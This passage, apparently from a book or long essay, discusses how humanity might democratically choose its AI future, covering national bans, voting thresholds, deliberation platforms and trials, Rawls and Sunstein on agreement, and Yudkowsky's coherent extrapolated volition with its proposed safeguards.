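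Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that support in Congress was unclear when Sanders announced his proposal. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that there is also a move to ban superintelligent AI in Britain, and says that the campaign group ControlAI is working with legislators in other countries.

Unlike a town's rules, a national law applies to a company wherever it builds in the country. But it would settle only what Americans may not build. Congress would not have chosen a target future, so people who want AI to remain a tool forever could vote for the bill alongside people who want superintelligence in 2040, which is probably a strength. The ban also needn't be permanent, whatever its sponsors call it, because a later Congress could repeal it.

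### How large a majority is enough

The Future of Life Institute's condition of "strong public buy-in" has no numerical threshold, and a few of the results above show that the choice of threshold can decide whether the condition is met.

| What people agreed to | Share | Over 50% | Over 60% | Over two-thirds | Over three-quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt expert-level AI until safe, or never build it | 57% | Yes | No | No | No |
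| Wait for safe superhuman AI, or never build it | 64% | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Regulate AI development heavily | 73% | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Make human control of AI a high priority | About 80% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Public support holds up in every test for the vaguest proposal, but only in the weakest test for the most demanding one. Anyone who wants to claim a public mandate can therefore do so by keeping the question general.

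There is a good argument for using a simple majority to choose between two options. The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that it is the only rule that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and lets one extra vote break a tie. A higher threshold favours the default option, so a dispute over the threshold is about which side has to persuade the public. If AI development continues unless two-thirds vote to stop it, 64% isn't enough and the companies carry on. If a ban stays in force unless two-thirds vote to lift it, the 34% who support the ban can keep it.

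A high threshold wouldn't solve Condorcet's cycle either. Each future in the cycle beat another with exactly two-thirds of the vote, so a rule that required more would end the cycle only by keeping the status quo, which for AI today is something close to F.

The harder a choice is to undo, the more agreement it should need, as with ending a long reflection. A simple majority might be enough to pause training for two years, since the next vote could end the pause. Even so, the patients who would die waiting are a reason to keep pauses short. A permanent transfer of power to AI, like the one in the last chapter of Plan A, would need far more agreement, and perhaps more than one vote, held several years apart, so that public fear or euphoria in a single year couldn't decide it.

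The threshold can also be too high. If everyone has to agree, any faction can hold out for concessions, and the result may resemble the weak coalition in Mont Fleur's Lame Duck scenario. No threshold avoids both dangers. Two-thirds seems to me the minimum for an irreversible step, though it doesn't settle how high the threshold should be.

### People without a vote

Every figure in that table comes from the United States, which has about 4% of the world's people. If 64% of American adults favour something, that is about 2% of the people an AI takeover would kill or a cure would save. Sanders says that "people throughout the world" must determine the future of AI, but his bill gives the decision to Congress and offers other countries negotiations. A worldwide referendum isn't practical, and many governments wouldn't allow an honest count. A treaty that many countries ratified would at least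 add their consent, though that consent would be mostly nominal for people who can't remove their rulers.

How countries' votes are weighted also matters. One vote per country would give Iceland as much say as India, while one vote per person would let a few large countries outvote all the rest. A rule could instead require both a majority of countries and a majority of the world's population. The European Union uses a similar rule for many of its decisions, requiring the support of 55% of member states representing 65% of the EU's population. This protects both small and large countries but makes agreement harder.

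Children can't vote either, although they will live with the results longest, and people who haven't been born can't answer a survey. If humanity survives for long, future people will far outnumber everyone alive today. Some governments appoint a guardian for them. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, who can advise public bodies and publish criticism but can't overrule them. A guardian could be given a veto over irreversible decisions about AI, but nobody could check whether the guardian had guessed future people's wishes correctly. The safest guess is that they would want to exist and have some choices left. That counts against risking extinction and making permanent settlements of any kind, including a ban that nobody could lift.

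Surveys and ballots are also limited because most of the people they reach answer before hearing the arguments. The 16% of Pew respondents who weren't sure how fast AI should advance may have given the most considered answer.

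## Public deliberation and extrapolated wishes as ways to choose

In a public deliberation, people hear one another's reasons before they answer, and may change their minds. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed going much further, with an AI that works out what people would want after far more learning and thinking than any of them could manage. Supporters of both methods want humanity, rather than a company or a president, to choose its future.

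### The case for letting humanity choose

Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* that every powerful system, whether a government, a company or an AI, tries to bring about some range of futures, which they call its alignment target. Anyone who chose one target for all such systems, or for a single all-powerful AI, would in effect be choosing humanity's future. They conclude that humanity should choose the target, because it should be able to choose its own future.

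Konya and colleagues assume that humanity should keep its power to choose, and tell readers who would rather hand it to a superior AI that the paper is probably not for them. But many people might want to hand over at least some of it. In a 2025 global survey by the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public input into AI, 37% thought AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives could, according to its report *How the World Lives with AI*. If most people wanted to give AI permanent control, following humanity's will would end the power to choose that the argument is meant to protect. Letting people delegate only what they can take back would avoid this, but it would impose a limit on humanity's will that humanity hadn't chosen.

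Whether choosing an AI's target amounts to choosing the future also depends on how power is distributed. In the plural world that Ramez Naam prefers, many AIs pursue different goals and no single target determines the outcome. The argument that choosing the target means choosing the future is strongest in the case people fear most, where one system becomes more powerful than everything else.

The hardest part is defining humanity's will. Following Thomas Hobbes, Konya and colleagues define a person's will as the considered preferences that lead to voluntary action. Humanity's will is then everyone's preferences together. They picture it as a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement about the future, such as "Do not harm animals unnecessarily". Each cell records how well the statement fits what that person wants.

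Turning a table of wishes into a decision still requires a rule for combining the rows, and Konya and colleagues deliberately don't choose one. Since majority votes can go in a cycle, the rule may determine which future is chosen. Konya and colleagues hope that discussion will make this easier, because people who learn what others need may think of an option that everyone likes better, though nothing guarantees that they will.

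Nobody could fill in the whole table of people's ratings of each other's statements. Suppose each person on Earth contributed one statement and then rated other people's, one every ten seconds, without sleeping. After a year they would have filled in 0.04% of the table, and finishing it would take more than 30 lifetimes. Any real exercise therefore collects only a tiny sample of the ratings, and whoever picks the questions influences the answer.

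### Finding statements that opposed groups accept

Ten people can all hear one another, and a good moderator will notice when somebody has a promising idea. With several hundred people, nobody has time to read every contribution. That is why small groups have usually deliberated on behalf of large populations. Software makes larger discussions possible by having each participant read only a few contributions:

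1. The organisers ask a question, and participants write short answers anonymously.
2. Each participant votes on a sample of the other answers.
3. Software compares how different groups voted and ranks highest the answers that opposed groups support. This is called bridging.
4. A language model drafts joint statements from the top answers, and the participants vote on the drafts.

*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes such a process among Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, in which OpenAI's GPT-4 models did the drafting.

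Bridging can produce a different winner from an ordinary vote. In a hypothetical group of 100 people, 80 are enthusiastic about AI and 20 are wary of it.

| Statement | Enthusiasts who agree | Wary people who agree | Everyone who agrees | Lower of the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build superintelligence as soon as possible | 90% | 15% | 75% | 15% |
| Let outside inspectors test powerful models before release | 70% | 65% | 69% | 65% |

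The statement about superintelligence has more support overall. But if the software ranks each statement by its support in the group that likes it least, the one about inspectors wins by 65% to 15%. Real systems use various formulas, but all of them reward support from across the groups.

This protects minorities, since 80 enthusiasts can't outvote 20 worried people. It also favours platitudes. "AI should benefit people" might get 98% agreement in both groups and score higher than both statements in the table, although a developer would learn almost nothing from it.

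The result also depends on how the software draws the groups. Seven of the 20 wary people reject inspections, perhaps because they want a complete ban. If the software put those seven in their own group, the lowest support for inspections in any group would drop from 65% to zero without anyone changing a vote. Whoever sets the number of groups can therefore influence the result, much as an organiser can by setting the order of votes.

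### Trials with the public

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans what rules an AI chatbot should follow. In this trial, called Collective Constitutional AI, participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, an online platform that uses bridging. Anthropic turned the statements with broad support into a constitution and trained a small model on it.

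About half of the ideas in the public's constitution matched those in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on making AI accessible to people with disabilities. The model trained on the public's constitution was about as capable and helpful as one trained on Anthropic's, and it showed less bias on a test of social stereotypes.

Some participants wanted AI to put the common good ahead of individual liberty, while others wanted the reverse. Neither statement had enough support across the groups, so Anthropic left both out. That is reasonable when deciding how a chatbot should behave, but people choosing a future will find it harder to avoid deciding which comes first.

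Google DeepMind tested a different method, the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues described in *Science* in 2024. Small groups of people in Britain wrote their opinions on a political question, such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafted several group statements, and a second model predicted how each person would rank them. The participants criticised the winning draft, and the system revised it.

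In experiments with more than 5,000 people, participants preferred the AI's statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points on average. The revised statements gave extra weight to the minority's criticisms. But the system didn't check whether anyone's claims were true, so a group could agree on something false.

*Initiating the Global AI Dialogues* describes sessions of several hours, held in Nigeria, Japan and Germany in the summer of 2024, in which people were asked what future they wanted. Neither trial included that question. Participants discussed a desirable future with generative AI in education, public services or the arts, considered the risks, and proposed measures to reach that future.

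The largest effort is the Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues. In 2025 it held seven rounds with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries, according to the project's *How the World Lives with AI*. Participants answered questions through an AI-assisted system that also recorded their reasons. Of the participants, 53% expected AI to improve their community's well-being and 23% expected AI to worsen it, but 55% thought good jobs would become harder to find.

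They also trusted AI chatbots more than the companies that make them, by 55% to about 34%. This should worry anyone who plans to use a chatbot as a mediator, because participants may trust its summary of their views without trusting the company that can adjust the chatbot.

AI may not help everyone equally either. In *AI as a deliberative partner fosters intercultural empathy for Americans* (2025), discussing issues one to one with a chatbot increased Americans' empathy for people from another culture but had no such effect on Latin American participants. The study links the gap to how well the models represent different cultures. A worldwide deliberation that relied on the same models might work best for people whose cultures the models already represent well.

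### Whether anyone had to listen

None of these results was binding on AI developers. Anthropic adopted one principle from the public's constitution, on respect for disability rights, when it released Claude 3 in 2024, but it chose which principle to adopt and could have adopted none.

The Collective Intelligence Project says the Global Dialogues should "inform" decisions about AI development. One round, described in *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, contributed to an industry forum on AI agents that included Meta and PayPal. Zarinah Agnew, the project's research director, also wants to use participants' answers to test whether AI models can predict what different communities think. These uses are real, but a company can ignore the answers without consequence. *Democracy and AI*, the project's review of 2025, acknowledges that "usable leverage remains limited".

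Konya and colleagues say that an exercise measures people's will only if participants understand how their actions will affect the future. They count elections and Taiwan's use of Polis, which influenced ride-sharing rules there. A vote that changes nothing, or whose effect nobody can explain, measures opinion instead. By this standard, the trials with AI developers have not yet measured anyone's will.

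A company could fix this by promising in advance to adopt any rule that passes a stated threshold and falls within published limits. Participants would then have a reason to think hard about their answers. The promise would be a risk for the company, so its willingness to make it would also show how much it wanted the public to decide.

Governments have not given the public a binding say either. In July 2026 the United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, separately from the Collective Intelligence Project's rounds. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries. Before the event, Connected by Data's *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) asked the organisers to lay the groundwork for a "Citizens'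 Track". The track would bring the findings of public dialogues into the sessions but leave the decisions to governments.

### Working back from a desired world

Most of these exercises ask people what they think of AI. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop that started instead with the future participants wanted. The organisers told them to imagine that it was ten years later and "picture the world you want to live in". The participants then worked backwards to the actions and research that could lead there. At Mont Fleur, by contrast, Adam Kahane had kept the group from discussing what should happen.

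Seventy-five people registered, 41 of them academics and 11 from industry. Most lived in the United States. They worked in groups of seven to nine. The groups' visions had a lot in common: shared prosperity, social justice, democratic control of AI, personal autonomy and a healthy environment. Participants wanted developers to treat their AI systems as a common resource.

Conflicts appeared when participants turned these visions into actions. One group wrote that openness is "compulsory", but also that systems should stay closed when this protects marginalised communities. Proposals included both shielding developers of open models from legal liability and holding developers liable for foreseeable harm. Participants also disagreed over whether openness was a goal in itself or only useful when it helped people, and whether releasing more models mattered more than helping people use them.

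The visions were unsurprisingly easier to agree on, since the organisers had invited people interested in open or socially responsible AI, few of whom would have objected to justice or prosperity. Unlike a liability law, a vision also doesn't require anyone to give anything up. The workshop's method is still useful because it exposed disagreements that the shared vision had hidden.

The organisers didn't aim for consensus because they thought seeking it tends to silence minorities and hide conflicts of interest. Bridging software does almost the opposite by ranking divisive statements lower. A government that wants to pass a rule next month needs the bridging list, but if it reads only that list, it won't know what people will fight about later.

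### Agreeing on rules without agreeing on ends

People have long lived under common rules without sharing a view of the good life. John Rawls explained how this could be stable in *Political Liberalism* (1993). He described an "overlapping consensus", in which people with different religions and philosophies support the same basic principles of justice, each for their own moral reasons. A Christian might support freedom of conscience because forced faith is worthless, and an atheist because people should think for themselves.

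Rawls contrasted this with a truce. In the sixteenth century, Catholics and Protestants sometimes tolerated each other because neither side could win. Both still thought a ruler should enforce the true religion, so toleration was likely to end once one side became strong enough to win.

The difference between a truce and an overlapping consensus matters a great deal for AI, because superintelligence could make one side strong enough to break an agreement without fearing the other. If America and China keep an agreement only while each fears the other, they have a truce, and a secret breakthrough could end it. An overlapping consensus would be safer, since each side would keep to the rules even if it could get away with breaking them. But it takes a long time to develop, and people who expect superintelligence within a few years may have to settle for a truce with good inspectors.

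The legal scholar Cass Sunstein described a less demanding kind of agreement in a 1995 article, *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*. People often agree on a particular decision without settling which principle justifies it. For example, they may all want to protect an endangered species, some because they think it has a right to exist and others because it might be useful to medicine.

Several AI policies could win support this way. A person who fears extinction, a person who fears racial bias and an investor who fears lawsuits could all want independent tests of powerful models. Participants in the workshop on openness, by contrast, agreed on broad values but not on actions. Sunstein's approach would be to set the values aside and look for actions that people support for different reasons.

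Agreeing on measures such as testing without discussing ends works well for the next decision, but it gives little guidance when circumstances change. People who agreed on testing may still disagree about what to do with a model that passes every test and can replace half the workforce. If they never discuss ends, AI companies will also keep choosing those ends by default.

People who disagree about an answer can also cooperate by agreeing on how to find it. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later explanation of Yudkowsky's proposal, gives the example of two physicists who disagree about the mass of an electron. Neither would accept the other's figure or the average of the two, but both would accept the result of a good experiment. Yudkowsky wanted a method that people with different values could accept in the same way.

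### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) starts with a man called Fred who has to choose between two boxes. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who hands him box A follows his instruction without helping him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" to mean what Fred wants in the deeper sense, which is box B.

Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence extrapolate the wishes of all humanity. It would act on "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and were more like the people we want to be. It would also model how people would influence one another as they matured together, because nobody forms their values alone. If Fred wants to kill a man out of hatred but also wishes he could stop hating, the AI would give weight to the second wish.

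Predictions like these can go wrong if Fred's future wishes depend on chance, contradict one another, or are so far from his present views that he couldn't understand them. The further the AI has to extrapolate, the less it should rely on the result.

"Coherent" means that the AI may act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree strongly and few people strongly disagree. Unlike in a majority vote, a firm conviction held by 10% of people could outweigh a weak, confused preference held by 60%. If nearly everyone would want to avoid extinction but people would never agree on pizza toppings, the AI should prevent extinction and take no action on toppings.

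The AI also needs more agreement to make something happen than to prevent it. In Yudkowsky's words, it should be "conservative about saying 'yes,' and listen carefully for 'no.'" If wiser versions of ourselves loved cheesecake for reasons we can't grasp, that might justify stopping anyone from destroying all of it, but it wouldn't justify filling our lives with it.

Yudkowsky called CEV an initial dynamic, meaning a first procedure used mainly to work out what procedure people would want next. He didn't intend it as a permanent government. People might want a constitution, a different AI or no AI at all. While writing the paper, he had second thoughts about his rules on agreement, because a need for compromise could make a bad first version too hard to replace.

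He proposed several safeguards:

- If people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI stops and calls a programmer or shuts down. It does not guess.
- Programmers may switch the AI off before the final decision to let it run, but they may not adjust its conclusions.
- A "Last Judge" might look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no.
- If the first version fails, the programmers get about three attempts in all. If they kept trying until they liked the answer, they would be choosing the future themselves.

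Arbital says nobody should try CEV with their first superintelligent AI, because the goal is too complicated to get right at the first attempt. The first AI should do some limited task that gets humanity out of immediate danger, and CEV is a candidate for what people could agree to do afterwards.

### Whose wishes count

Yudkowsky would include everyone alive, including babies and people who have never heard of AI. He would leave out animals, the dead and people not yet born, at least at the start. Arbital defends this by arguing that "everyone alive" is a simple rule that people could agree on, and that the AI would still protect the others if living people, on reflection, would want it to. If the programmers included animals from the start and this was a mistake, it would be hard to undo.

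A commenter on Arbital doubts that giving every living person equal weight is the obvious choice. A rich person might want influence in proportion to wealth, and a traditional person might want to count everyone who has ever lived. Equal weight would also greatly reduce the influence of the researchers, investors and regulators who are best placed to start the fight over AI that it is meant to prevent. The commenter accepts that a superintelligence might create enough wealth to satisfy everyone who just wants a good life, but points out that many people also care about what the whole world is like, and those wishes can conflict however rich everybody is.

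Most people's extrapolated wishes might be terrible. Suppose 90% of people would, even on reflection, let the owners of artificial minds enslave those minds. Arbital suggests extrapolating the wishes of everyone who contributed to the project and giving them a yes-or-no vote on the result. If they reject it, the AI tries again without the parts of people's wishes that would ignore everyone else if given the power. If the contributors reject that too, the AI shuts down. This might prevent a terrible outcome, but it also gives the people who built the AI a veto over humanity's future.

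Thomas Cederborg showed that the rule for combining wishes can be dangerous too. Imagine that AI representatives bargain on everyone's behalf, and a lottery makes one random person dictator if they fail to agree. Now suppose 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and this hell is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. If a good future is worth 1 to the other 99%, the lottery is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to them. They would be better off with a future worth 0, so the 1% could demand almost everything in return for agreeing.

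Yudkowsky agreed in 2023 that this was reason enough not to use such a lottery. He added that anyone who couldn't reliably spot the problem, possibly including himself, wasn't smart enough to implement CEV. The flaw was in one bargaining rule, not in CEV as a whole, but it shows that a lot can depend on a detail that sounds fair.

### Who sets the starting rules

Programmers would have to define "knew more" and "thought faster" before the AI could extrapolate humanity's wishes. Yudkowsky acknowledged that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision". He thought the programmers had no special right to make it, so he looked for rules that would be acceptable whoever was in charge.

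His test was to imagine advising terrorists who were building a superintelligence and sincerely didn't want to ruin the future. They wouldn't adopt his values, but they might agree to allow for their own errors and count everyone's wishes if they saw that they would want him to do the same. Arbital makes a similar point about the ancient Greeks, who might have programmed an AI to seek glorious deaths in battle. Programming it to find out what they would want if they knew more would have been better for everyone, including their descendants.

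This is a good argument against writing one group's morality into an AI, but it doesn't make the method neutral. CEV assumes that people get closer to the truth by learning facts and considering more arguments. Yudkowsky's answer to religious believers is that if their scripture really is the source of all goodness, the extrapolation will show this. Someone who thinks people find God through humility or grace, rather than by thinking faster, has no reason to accept that assurance.

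People who distrust any collective decision might prefer to give each person their own AI, which would extrapolate that person's wishes and bargain with the other AIs. Yudkowsky replied that humanity could move from a collective procedure to an individual one but not back, so it should start with the collective one. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* adds that separate AIs would have no way to catch a moral mistake that everyone shares. But a collective procedure could overrule someone on a matter they consider an absolute right. Yudkowsky admitted this and offered only the Last Judge as protection.

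### How anyone could check

Researchers can check the Habermas Machine's predictions by asking participants to rank the statements, and Agnew's tests compare a model's predictions with what communities actually say. But nobody can check a prediction of what humanity would think after becoming much wiser, because nobody can ask that wiser humanity. An AI that is excellent at predicting people's present answers could still be wrong about their idealised ones.

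A Last Judge could read the results and still not know whether they were good. An American from 1800 who saw the year 2000 would have been shocked by much of it, including interracial marriage, and might have tried to prevent that future. Yudkowsky expected any good future to contain something that would horrify people today. The judge would have to decide whether a shocking result came from moral progress or a malfunctioning machine, without having learned what our wiser selves would know.

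Unless a judge reviews the outcome beforehand, a programming error could destroy the world, but any judge will be tempted to reject outcomes they merely dislike. Limiting the judge to a yes-or-no answer reduces this temptation because they can't redesign the future, though somebody still has to appoint them.

Public deliberation is a much weaker way to correct human ignorance than coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), but participants can reject a summary that misrepresents them. With CEV, the AI might treat a protest as a sign that the protester didn't know enough. Yudkowsky recognized that people could badly abuse this idea. In ordinary life, he wrote, if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", and nobody should believe a politician who claims to know Fred's true wishes better than Fred does. He made an exception for a superintelligence because it might extrapolate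 far more reliably than a person can. Anyone relying on that exception would need evidence that the AI could extrapolate that reliably, and nobody yet knows how to get it.
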